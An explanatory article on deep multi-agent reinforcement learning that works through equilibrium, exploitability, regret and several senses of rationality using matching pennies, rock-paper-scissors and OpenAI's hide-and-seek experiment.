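# Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and the Meaning of Rational Behaviour in Competitive Games

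## Games, learning players and six tests of rationality

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, so each program's reward depends on what the others do. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have combined it with deep neural networks. Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018), in *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the board game Go and the team video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II among the successes of this approach. The designers write the rules of the game, the reward and the learning procedure, but training produces the strategy, and the designers then have to find out what it is.

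"Rational" has several meanings in this field, and a player can be rational in one sense but clearly irrational in another. A winning strategy therefore may not be rational in every sense.

### How a policy learns from reward

An agent is a decision-maker, which in a game is a player. At each step it receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. One complete run of the game is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards from some point onward. For long or endless episodes, the sum needs a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^*t* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards.

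A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. (Game theorists call a policy a "strategy" and a reward a "payoff".) In a tiny problem, the policy can be a table with one row per situation. Go has far too many situations for a table, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. The network takes a situation as input and outputs action probabilities, and training adjusts its weights. What the network learns also carries over to similar situations that did not come up in training.

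The reward scores only the action taken and does not identify the right one. Policy-gradient methods, a large family of algorithms, work around this limitation in three steps. First, the agent plays with its current policy, drawing actions at random according to their probabilities. The algorithm then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the return was than the policy's average from that situation. Finally, it adjusts the weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. Training consists of a very large number of these adjustments.

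Matching pennies is simple enough to work through a policy-gradient update by hand. Two players each lay down a coin. If the coins match, one player (the matcher) wins 1 from the other, and if they differ the matcher pays 1. Suppose the matcher begins by playing heads half the time, against an opponent who plays heads 70% of the time. Heads then earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 a round, tails earns −0.4, and the half-and-half policy earns 0, so heads has an advantage of 0.4 over the current policy. Let a single weight θ set the probability of heads through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 the gradient of the expected reward is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and one step of size 1 raises the probability of heads from 50% to about 55%. Further steps move it towards 100%. The opponent's preference for heads affects the updates only through the rewards.

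### Opponents that learn

That omission is harmful only when the opponent is also learning, because an opponent with a fixed strategy is just part of the environment, like a biased slot machine. As the matcher plays heads more often, tails becomes more profitable for the other player, whose probability of playing heads starts to fall from 70%. Once that probability drops below 50%, the matcher's best action is tails, but everything the matcher has learned favours heads.

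Albrecht and colleagues explain that, from one agent's point of view, the probability of reaching a given next state is the game's own transition probability averaged over what the other agents are likely to do, so it changes whenever they change. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out that the optimal policy changes too, because it depends on the other agents' policies. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) calls the classical framework of reinforcement learning inappropriate for multi-agent learning because it assumes a stationary environment.

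Practitioners often use single-agent algorithms anyway. In independent learning, each agent runs one and treats the other agents as part of its environment. The results can compete with those of purpose-built methods, even though the usual guarantees no longer hold. Self-play trains a policy against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents change as it learns. Whether training converges or cycles depends on the game and the algorithm.

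### What kind of game

Most of this work is based on a general model called the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Michael Littman called it a Markov game in his 1994 work on learning in games. It consists of a set of players, a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each player, a probability for every possible transition between states, and a distribution over starting states. In each state, all players choose their actions at once. The next state and each player's reward depend only on the current state, the players' joint action and chance. A stochastic game with only one state is the same small game played repeatedly, and one with only one player is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

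In a zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. In a general-sum game, gains and losses need not cancel, so all players can do well or badly together. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version Albrecht and colleagues use, two players get −1 each if both cooperate and −3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. The reward function, not the setting, determines which kind of game it is. In an early experiment by Tampuu and colleagues, described by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, two learning agents played the video game Pong and either competed or cooperated depending on how they were rewarded.

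Games also differ in what the players can see. In games of perfect information, such as chess and Go, the player to move knows the whole position and how it came about. A game has imperfect information when something relevant is hidden, such as the opponent's cards or unscouted parts of a map. Simultaneous moves also hide information. *NashDreamer* (2026), a paper on learning in zero-sum games of imperfect information, treats a simultaneous move as two turns in which the second player does not see what the first one did. Under imperfect information, a policy has to be based on the history of observations, and it often has to randomise, since a predictable player's actions reveal hidden information to the opponent.

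### Best response, equilibrium, exploitability and regret

A best response is a policy that earns the highest possible average payoff against the other players' given policies. There can be more than one. Against a matching-pennies opponent who plays heads with probability 1/2 each round, every policy earns 0 on average, so every policy is a best response.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the others. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game of simultaneous choice has at least one. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy also guarantees at least a fixed expected payoff, called the value of the game, against any opponent. This result goes back to John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. In matching pennies, the value is 0, and at equilibrium both players choose heads or tails with equal probability.

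The guarantee does not hold outside two-player zero-sum games. Albrecht and colleagues give a coordination game in which two players earn 10 each if both choose A or both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Both outcomes are equilibria, but if one player follows the A equilibrium and the other follows the B equilibrium, each earns 0 despite playing an equilibrium policy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation would.

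Few trained players reach an exact equilibrium, so researchers measure how far off they are. Exploitability is the amount that a worst-case opponent could gain against a policy, counted from the value of equilibrium play. For player 1 in a two-player zero-sum game, *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) has the definition in this form:

exploitability(π₁) = max over π₂ of *u*₂(π₁, π₂) − *v*₂

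Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, *u*₂ is player 2's expected return and *v*₂ is what player 2 gets at equilibrium. A value of zero means no opponent can get more than *v*₂ against π₁. A related measure, NashConv, takes one policy for each player and adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response.

Papers define exploitability differently, so their figures need to be compared with care. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for games, defines it as NashConv divided by the number of players. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as the largest gain open to any single player. If a matcher always plays heads against the opponent who plays heads 70% of the time, the matcher's exploitability by the formula above is 1, because an opponent who switched to tails would win every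 round. NashConv for the pair is 1.4, because the matcher cannot gain anything while the opponent could go from −0.4 to 1. The *OpenSpiel* definition gives 0.7.

A computer can calculate these numbers exactly in a small game. *NashDreamer* queried the trained network in every situation a player can distinguish, then computed the best responses by working through the complete game tree. This is not feasible in large games. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) instead trains a reinforcement learner to find the best reply to a player's policy, which is a single-agent problem once that policy is fixed. The policy's weakness is at least as large as the learner's winnings, apart from sampling error. If the learner wins nothing, the policy may be sound or the learner may have failed to find its weakness. For this reason, *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*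 does not certify an equilibrium on the basis of trained responses.

In general-sum games, even an exact figure for how much a player could gain by switching actions needs careful interpretation. Albrecht and colleagues construct a game whose only equilibrium pays each player 100. Another pair of actions in that game pays each player 1, and neither player can gain more than 1 by switching alone. That pair is nearly an equilibrium when measured by the gain from switching, but its payoffs are far below those of the actual equilibrium.

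Regret looks backwards. It is how much more a player would have earned by the best single fixed choice in hindsight, holding the other players' moves as they were:

regret = max over *a* of Σ [ *R*(*a*, others' actions) − *R*(own action, others' actions) ]

where *R* is the player's reward and the sum runs over all rounds. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma that Albrecht and colleagues work through, a player ends on −21 where constant defection would have given −15, so the regret is 6, or 0.6 a round. The comparison is a little unreal, because opponents who adapt would have answered constant defection differently. And low regret is not the same as high earnings: in the one-shot or finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the only way for both players to have no regret is for both to defect every time.

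### Six meanings of "rational"

There is no agreed definition of rationality by which to choose among these ideas. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) surveyed how the word is used in artificial intelligence, economics, philosophy and psychology, and found no unified account of a rational agent, even within AI. AI researchers tend to look for optimal outcomes, economists for utility maximisation, and philosophers for logical reasoning. Psychologists have long disagreed about the standard itself, in a dispute known as the rationality wars. Six tests cover the meanings that matter for players that learn by reinforcement.

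1. Choosing the action of highest true value. A player passes if no other available action had a higher expected return, whatever its own network estimated. The standard comes from expected-utility theory, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi discuss it under the name of perfect rationality. In a game like Go, the true value of a move is the result it leads to if both sides play perfectly from there on.

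2. Playing a best response to the opponents actually met. Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, made this a formal requirement and named it rationality: if the other players settle on fixed policies, the learner must settle on a best response to them. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *AWESOME*, keep the requirement but avoid the name, because in economics it already means something else.

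3. Being unexploitable. A player passes if its exploitability is zero, so that even an opponent who knew its policy could not gain by the knowledge. This is von Neumann's standard for two-player zero-sum games, and it makes no reference to who the opponent is.

4. Having no regret. A learner passes if its average regret per round falls to zero or below as play goes on. The test comes from the theory of learning in repeated games, and it grades a whole record of play, mistakes during training included.

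5. Doing the best one's resources allow. Herbert Simon argued that people with limited time, knowledge and computing power do not maximise but "satisfice", taking the first option that is good enough. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), turned the idea into a property of programs: roughly, an agent is bounded-optimal if its program is the best that its architecture can run in its task environment.

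6. Acting for reasons. Here it is not enough that the action was a good one; the player must have taken it because of what spoke for it. The test belongs to the philosophical tradition that ties rationality to justification, and philosophers disagree over what a machine would have to be like to pass.

Most work on game-playing systems reports on tests 2 and 3 because behaviour can be observed directly, while reasoning has to be inferred. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also observe that AI researchers usually care more about the result than the reasoning. They warn against judging a system by a standard it was not trained to meet, for example by expecting correct answers from a language model trained to predict the next word. Similarly, a game-playing system trained for a high win rate against copies of itself is not trained for zero exploitability, so failing test 3 may show only that its designers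 had a different goal.

Russell and Subramanian proposed bounded optimality, the standard in test 5, because they thought that perfect rationality makes demands no real system can satisfy. Results in game theory make this objection more precise. According to Albrecht and colleagues, nobody knows an efficient algorithm for computing Nash equilibria in general-sum games, even with two players, and there probably is none. An efficient method does exist for two-player zero-sum games in matrix form, but writing Go as a matrix would take a row for every complete plan of play. Some allowance for computational limits is therefore unavoidable, but the strict version of test 5 is very hard to apply. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* proves bounded optimality for a simple class of agents, but applying the strict test to a large neural network would mean comparing the network with every other setting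 of its weights. Claims under test 5 therefore tend to be that one player did better than others with similar computing resources.

### The tests applied to matching pennies

The opponent who plays heads 70% of the time is enough to make the tests give different verdicts. Below are three policies for the matcher, with average results per round.

| Matcher plays heads | Earns against the 70% opponent | Earns against a worst-case opponent | Regret against the 70% opponent |
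|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.4 | −1 | 0 |
| 75% of the time | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Always playing heads is the best response, so it passes test 2, but it fails test 3 as badly as any policy can, since an opponent who noticed would play tails and win every round. The even mixture passes test 3 but fails test 2, because it gives up 0.4 a round for protection it doesn't need against this opponent. The policy in between fails both. From the even mixture to constant heads, each extra 0.1 of expected profit per round adds 0.25 to the expected loss per round against a worst-case opponent. The mathematics doesn't settle how much of this risk a sensible player should accept, which depends on how sure the player is that the opponent will keep playing heads 70% of the time.

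Suppose instead that the opponent plays heads 70 times in the first 100 rounds and then plays only tails for the next 100. A matcher who always plays heads is 40 up at the halfway point and finishes 60 down. Constant tails would have finished 60 up, so the regret is 120, or 0.6 a round, compared with zero at the halfway point. Passing test 4 requires a player that changes its choices as the evidence changes, which neither constant heads nor a permanent even mixture does.

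Test 1's verdict here depends on what "true value" means. If the opponent's 70% counts as a fact about the world, heads has a true value of 0.4 and the test gives the same verdict as test 2. If true value means value under perfect play by both sides, heads and tails are both worth 0 and every action passes. The test is most useful in games of perfect information, where a position has a value that does not depend on guesses about the opponent. Under test 5, a machine that cannot randomise is not at fault for failing to play an even mixture. Some learning algorithms have this limit because they can represent only policies that always pick the same action in the same situation. The best such a machine can do against the 70% opponent is to play heads every time.

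Conitzer and Sandholm's algorithm is meant to combine the benefits of tests 2 and 3. It starts from an equilibrium computed in advance and tracks how often the other players choose each action. If those frequencies depart from the equilibrium but appear stable from one block of rounds to the next, it adapts to them. When they no longer appear stable, it returns to the equilibrium and starts again. In matching pennies, it would start at 50%, detect the opponent's 70%, switch to heads, and return to 50% some time after the opponent changed. The proofs cover repeated games whose payoffs the algorithm already knows and whose equilibrium it can compute, conditions far from those in StarCraft. The algorithm can also still be exploited while it is adapting, because it plays one action repeatedly and an opponent who anticipated this could take advantage until the next check.

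None of these figures shows whether a player passes test 6. A matcher who has counted the opponent's coins and decided on heads has the same record as a matcher whose coin is glued to the table heads up, and the two score alike on tests 2, 3 and 4. The policy-gradient learner that moved gradually from 50% to 55% and beyond also ends up at heads, and it is not obvious which of the two matchers it resembles.

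## Rock-paper-scissors: why self-play learning cycles and what makes it settle

In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, that policy has an expected score of 0 against every opponent. A policy consists of just three probabilities, so a learner needs no neural network and the training can be worked out by hand. Ordinary self-play still fails to settle on the equilibrium, and the same cause affects learning in much larger games of imperfect information.

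### One lap around the equilibrium

Suppose both players start by choosing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An action's value is the chance that it wins minus the chance that it loses. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so its value is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Paper is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and scissors is worth 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

The multiplicative-weights update, a standard learning rule, multiplies each action's probability by e^(ηq), where *q* is the action's value and η is the step size, then rescales the products to sum to 1. With η = 0.5, the three products are 0.476, 0.349 and 0.181, and the new policy is (0.473, 0.347, 0.180). Both players started with the same policy and face the same action values, so one row of numbers describes both. The value of the game is 0, so the best reply's payoff equals the policy's exploitability.

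| Updates | Current policy | Best reply to it earns | Average policy so far | Best reply to the average earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.28, 0.54, 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.40, 0.42, 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.13, 0.45, 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.30, 0.47, 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 15 | 0.21, 0.16, 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.25, 0.41, 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.57, 0.09, 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.38 | 0.04 |
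| 25 | 0.66, 0.26, 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.36, 0.30, 0.33 | 0.03 |

While both players favour rock, paper wins more often than it loses, so both move to paper. Scissors then has the advantage, and after that rock does again. After 25 updates, the policy has gone once around the equilibrium and ended up further from it than it started. Smaller steps would bring the path closer to a closed loop but would not make it spiral inwards. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, shows that the plain update either orbits or spirals outwards near an equilibrium of this kind.

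The average policy is much less exploitable, because playing rock too often in one part of the cycle offsets playing it too rarely in another. To play the average of these 26 policies, a player picks one at random before each game and follows it to the end. The final policy, which is the last of the 26, is almost twenty times as exploitable as the average.

Regret explains the gap. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) explains that in a two-player zero-sum game, the two players' regrets per round add up to the total that both could gain by deviating from their average policies. Here each player averaged 0 over the 26 rounds, and the best fixed action, rock, would have averaged 0.03. Each player's regret is therefore 0.03 per round, which is also the average policy's exploitability in the last row.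 These learners nearly pass test 4 (no regret) while their current policy fails test 3 (being unexploitable) by more than it did at the start.

### Two classical remedies

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. Each player keeps a tally of the opponent's past actions, treats the frequencies as the opponent's policy and plays a best response to them. If each tally starts with five rocks, three papers and two scissors, and ties leave the choice unchanged, both players choose paper for 6 rounds, then scissors for 12, rock for 15 and paper for 18. The runs get longer, but each one shifts the frequencies less. At the end of these four runs, the best response to the tally earns 0.25, 0.18, 0.14 and 0.11, respectively. In two-player zero-sum games the frequencies converge to an equilibrium, although each player's next action is always predictable.

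Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, uses regret directly. In a game with one decision, the player keeps a running total of how much more each action would have earned, then plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to them. After the first round of the example the totals are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, so both players switch entirely to paper. After the second they are −1.1, 0.3 and 0.8, so both play paper 27% of the time and scissors 73%. In a larger game the algorithm keeps separate totals for every situation that a player can distinguish. It weights each action's value by the probability that chance and the opponent's play would lead to that situation, which is why the method is called "counterfactual". Low regret in every situation means low regret in the whole game, so the average policy approaches equilibrium.

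CFR became the standard method for poker, but both remedies are hard to combine with neural networks. Fictitious play needs a new best response at every iteration, which in deep learning means solving an entire reinforcement learning problem each time, as Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. Estimating counterfactual values from sampled games usually involves dividing by small probabilities, which makes the estimates very noisy. Both methods' guarantees also apply to the average strategy, which is hard to compute with neural networks. Liu and colleagues describe storing many snapshots of the network, which takes a lot of memory, or training a second network to imitate the average, which adds its own errors.

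### A pull towards a reference policy

Regularisation aims to make the final policy itself settle, by adding a penalty that keeps the policy near a reference. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, studied a method of this kind under the name magnetic mirror descent. Its update is:

π_(t+1) = argmax over π of { E_(a∼π)[*q*_t(*a*)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t) }

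The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term is the expected value of the new policy, and it moves probability towards actions that currently do well. The second penalises distance from a reference policy ρ, called the "magnet", which is often uniform random play. The temperature α sets the strength of this penalty. The third term keeps the new policy close to the current one, π_t, and a smaller step size η keeps it closer.

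For a choice among a few actions, the solution has a simple form:

π_(t+1) ∝ [ π_t · ρ^(αη) · e^(η*q*_t) ]^(1/(1+αη))

If α is 0, this is the multiplicative-weights update. With α and η both 0.5 and a uniform magnet, the only change is to raise each product to the power 0.8 before rescaling, which brings their ratios closer to 1. From the same start, the products 0.476, 0.349 and 0.181 become 0.552, 0.430 and 0.255, and the new policy is (0.446, 0.348, 0.206). After five updates it is (0.32, 0.40, 0.28). After ten it is (0.31, 0.35, 0.35), and the best reply to it earns 0.04, compared with 0.32 under plain multiplicative weights. The policy still circles the equilibrium, but it spirals inward, and after twenty updates every probability is within 0.01 of a third.

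Sokota and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games with one simultaneous choice, this update converges exponentially fast if η is at most α divided by the square of the largest payoff. The example just meets that condition. The temperature must be above zero, because without the penalty the guarantee no longer holds and the cycling returns.

This example makes the method look better than it is, though, because the magnet happens to be the equilibrium. If rock's win over scissors is worth 2 instead of 1, the equilibrium becomes (0.25, 0.50, 0.25), but with α = 0.5 and a uniform magnet the learners settle at about (0.34, 0.44, 0.22), where the best reply earns 0.12. At α = 0.1 they settle at (0.27, 0.50, 0.23), where the best reply earns 0.03. To reach the true equilibrium, the designer has to lower the temperature during training or let the magnet move. Sokota and colleagues tried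 both on small games such as simplified poker. Both did about as well as CFR or better, but an improved version of CFR did best.

The regularised learners settle at what economists call a quantal response equilibrium. Each player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^(*q*/α), so better actions are more likely but worse ones still occur. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, interpret the temperature α as a degree of bounded rationality. This is a looser idea than doing the best one's resources allow (test 5), because the designer sets the temperature to stop the cycling, and a computer could easily work out a better reply in rock-paper-scissors.

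In games with many successive decisions, the proof for magnetic mirror descent covers only a version that updates complete plans of play. The version that updates each decision separately, as reinforcement learning does, converged in experiments, but this was not proven. Liu and colleagues later gave the first policy-gradient method with a guarantee for such games. The guarantee is that at least one policy produced during training comes close to the regularised equilibrium, though it may not be the last one.

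### Generic algorithms against specialised ones

For about a decade, most researchers assumed that ordinary policy gradients would not work in games of imperfect information, so they built deep-learning versions of the classical remedies instead. Rudolph and colleagues doubted this assumption. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, already has a counterpart to each term of magnetic mirror descent. It raises expected reward, limits the size of each update, and usually includes a bonus for randomness, which acts much like a uniform magnet.

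They tested the idea on five games: Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between about 6 million and 27 million situations that a player can distinguish, which is large for this kind of test but small enough to compute exploitability exactly instead of relying on a trained opponent that might miss a weakness. Three of the seven algorithms were generic policy-gradient methods: PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent. The others were NFSP, based on fictitious play; ESCHER, based on CFR; PSRO, which trains best responses to mixtures of earlier policies; and R-NaD, the regularised method behind the Stratego player DeepNash. For each game, they ran every algorithm three times with each of 50 settings, then ten more times with each of its five best settings, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps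 each.

None of the four specialised methods outperformed the generic ones, which all did about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases. PSRO did well only occasionally, in one of the Hex games, and ESCHER was never competitive. Sokota and colleagues had earlier found that PPO did not reliably become less exploitable with training, but they ran it mostly on default settings. Rudolph and colleagues gave it much more randomness than is usual in single-agent problems, which may explain the difference.

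The result is strong evidence against dismissing generic methods, but it doesn't establish a permanent ranking of the families. Four of the five games are much alike, the study tested only one of many variants from each classical family, and longer training might have changed the order. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge this. Because they expected this outcome from the start, they published their tuning results for others to check.

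Work from 2026 has mostly tried to improve the generic methods. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, found that PPO's usual advantage estimate is noisy because it is based on one sampled continuation of the game and so includes the luck of every later random choice. In most single-agent problems this noise fades as the policy becomes more certain, but an equilibrium policy often has to stay random. In matching pennies, for example, the first player's heads can score +1 or −1 depending on the second player's coin, even though its true advantage at equilibrium is 0. Fan and Farina reduce the noise by averaging over all possible next actions, using a second network's estimates of their values. On three of the games that Rudolph and colleagues used, this lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned generic baselines.

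In long games, a learner may also rarely reach the decisions that matter. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, built games in which players have to walk across a grid to carry out each move. Starting some training episodes from recorded mid-game positions led to lower exploitability with the same computing budget. However, the policy can then approach the equilibrium of a slightly different game. If training begins in the middle of a poker hand, for example, the opponent's likely cards may differ from those in a hand played from the deal. Labelling each episode by how it started greatly reduced this problem.

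When most actions are useless, a uniform magnet keeps pulling the policy towards them. In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a running average of the network's past weights. This made little difference in ordinary rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs. In a version where players had to walk to a square or forfeit the round, the running average led to low exploitability within 2 million steps, while learning with a uniform magnet whose strength fell steadily did not start until about 7 million. The policy with the moving magnet still circled close to the equilibrium, and the averaged network was often less exploitable than the latest one, so averaging remains useful.

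Moving references can also fall too far behind the current policy. Savcı found that a running average and a periodically reset snapshot did equally well at their best settings, but that both could pull the policy back to an outdated, exploitable one. At one pair of conventional settings, this happened in 10 of 40 runs with the snapshot and in none with the running average. Across the full range of settings, the difference was not statistically clear. The accompanying proof of convergence applies only near an equilibrium.

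### Rational learners and convergent learners

The example also separates rationality, which is Bowling and Veloso's name for test 2, from convergence. They call a learning algorithm convergent if it is certain to settle on a fixed policy, usually on the condition that its opponents learn in a specified way, such as by the same algorithm. If two rational learners both settle, each is playing a best response to the other, so they have reached an equilibrium.

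Plain best-response learners find the best response to a fixed opponent but don't settle in self-play. Against an opponent who always plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, multiplicative weights and fictitious play both move to paper and stay there, earning 0.3 a round on average. Against a copy of itself, neither keeps a fixed policy, because every adjustment by one player gives the other a reason to adjust.

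By contrast, magnetic mirror descent with the temperature fixed at α = 0.5 converges in self-play, but against the fixed opponent it settles at about (0.25, 0.55, 0.20) and earns 0.10 instead of 0.30. Under Bowling and Veloso's definition, it is therefore convergent in this game but not rational. The penalty that stops the cycling also prevents the learner from fully exploiting a weak opponent, unless the temperature falls towards zero.

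Bowling and Veloso tried to get both properties by varying the speed of learning. Under their "win or learn fast" rule, a player changes its policy slowly when it is doing better than its own average policy would and quickly when it is doing worse. They proved that their algorithm was rational, but most of the evidence for convergence came from experiments. In a follow-up, *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (2002), they proved convergence in self-play for a restricted class of repeated matrix games.

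Two results show why nobody has extended such guarantees to all games. In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied "uncoupled" learning rules, in which a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs. Agents that learn only from their own rewards follow such rules. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no deterministic, continuous-time uncoupled rule that responds only to current play can lead to Nash equilibrium in every game. Their counterexamples include games with just three players, two actions each and a single equilibrium.

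In 2023, Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou, Georgios Piliouras and Kelly Spendlove dropped the uncoupled condition and showed that, for some general-sum games, no continuous rule whose resting points are exactly the equilibria can lead to them from every starting point. The games in that proof are degenerate, meaning that they depend on exact coincidences among the payoffs. But they also proved a version for approximate equilibria that covers a set of games of positive measure, so the obstacle isn't confined to such coincidences.

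Neither theorem contradicts the convergence results for two-player zero-sum games. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* presents simple best-response dynamics that converge even in zero-sum games with many states. Leonardos and colleagues study networks of more than two players, who compete in pairs and whose suitably weighted payoffs sum to zero. Their learners always reach a quantal response equilibrium if every player keeps exploring, but can cycle if some players stop.

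### Whether equilibrium is the right goal

Even when learners can reach an equilibrium, it may not be what a player should want. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) made this case in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2007. One of their examples is the 2005 world rock-paper-scissors championship in Toronto, which drew 495 entrants. The winner described his method as reading his opponents' minds. An equilibrium player would have won about as many decided rounds as he lost, and so would have been unlikely to win the tournament. Repeating even a small game creates an enormous number of possible strategies, and Shoham and colleagues doubt that players consider them all, or that equilibrium is much of a guide to what players do or should do.

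Another of their examples shows how a player can benefit from teaching its opponent. One player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right. Down always gives the first player 1 point more than Up, whatever the other does. But an attentive opponent learns to choose Left if the first player keeps choosing Down, and Right if the first player keeps choosing Up, so the first player gets 2 points a round from Down and 3 from Up. A learner that always plays a best response to the opponent's current behaviour would never discover this, because it would always choose Down.

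Shoham and colleagues still expected two players who repeated rock-paper-scissors for long enough to drift towards equilibrium, especially if the players were computer programs, and they acknowledged that approximate equilibria had helped in poker. In a reply in the same journal, *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, Tuyls and Parsons (2007) approached the argument from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread or die out over time. Stone (2007), in another reply, *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, thought that the original article still relied too much on game theory. In simulated robot soccer, 22 players each make decisions ten times a second with incomplete information, and modelling this as a formal game does little to help anyone play it.

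Stone also objected to a remark that there was no prior reason to expect single-agent learning methods to work in games with several learners. He answered that there was no prior reason to rule them out either, and that they might be a useful first attempt. The results for tuned PPO support his view, at least for two-player zero-sum games.

The best defence of equilibrium in those games is practical. Rudolph and colleagues note that a designer often cannot know which opponents a player will meet, and that in complex games even a policy with low but positive exploitability tends to win reliably. This advantage doesn't show in rock-paper-scissors, because rock, paper and scissors all break even against the equilibrium policy. In most games, players can make many kinds of mistakes. If the championship had also let players forfeit a round by accident, an equilibrium player would have gained from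 everyone who did.

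## Hide-and-seek: strategies the designers did not plan

In rock-paper-scissors, two learners that keep adapting to each other return to the same three actions, but in a game with more possible strategies, the same process can lead to behaviour that neither side has shown before. In the best-known example, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI researchers trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. Six strategies appeared one after another, and the researchers had not expected the last two.

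### The arena and the reward

The game ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each team had one to three agents. The arena contained randomly generated walls and rooms, along with boxes and ramps that agents could grab, move and lock in place so that the other team could not move them. A game lasted 240 steps. The first 96 were a preparation phase, in which the seekers could not move and nobody earned any reward. In each later step, every hider received +1 if the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents also received a penalty for going too far outside the arena.

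This reward does not depend on boxes or ramps, and moving a box during the preparation phase brings no immediate reward. Policy-gradient training can still reinforce the move, because it credits each action with the return that follows. Suppose hiders who only run away stay hidden for 60 of the last 144 steps, for a return of 60 − 84 = −24. In a few games, they happen to push a box across a doorway first and stay hidden for 100 steps, for a return of 100 − 44 = 56. Without discounting, the return is 80 points higher in the games with the box, so training makes the actions in those games more likely, including pushing the box.

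Baker and colleagues used an ordinary training method, self-play with PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm that did well in the tests on small games of imperfect information. All the agents shared one set of network weights, but each acted on its own observations and memory. The scale of the training was unusual. With the default settings, the agents took about 132 million games, or 31.7 billion steps, over 34 hours to reach the fourth strategy. According to OpenAI's account of the project, runs with much smaller batches, which used less recorded play for each update, never reached that strategy in the games allotted to them.

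### Six strategies in order

The counts below are the approximate totals in Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019).

| Games played | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and walls |
| 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp against the shelter and climb in |
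| 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| Almost 390 million | Seekers | Use a locked ramp to get on top of a box, then ride the box to the shelter |
| 458 million | Hiders | Lock the boxes before the seekers can use them |

An agent can ride a box, which the researchers called "box surfing", because the simulator lets it apply a force to itself even when it is not standing on the ground. If it grabs the box underneath it and pushes itself forward, the box moves too. A seeker needs a ramp to climb onto a box, but it can still use a locked ramp by bringing a box to it.

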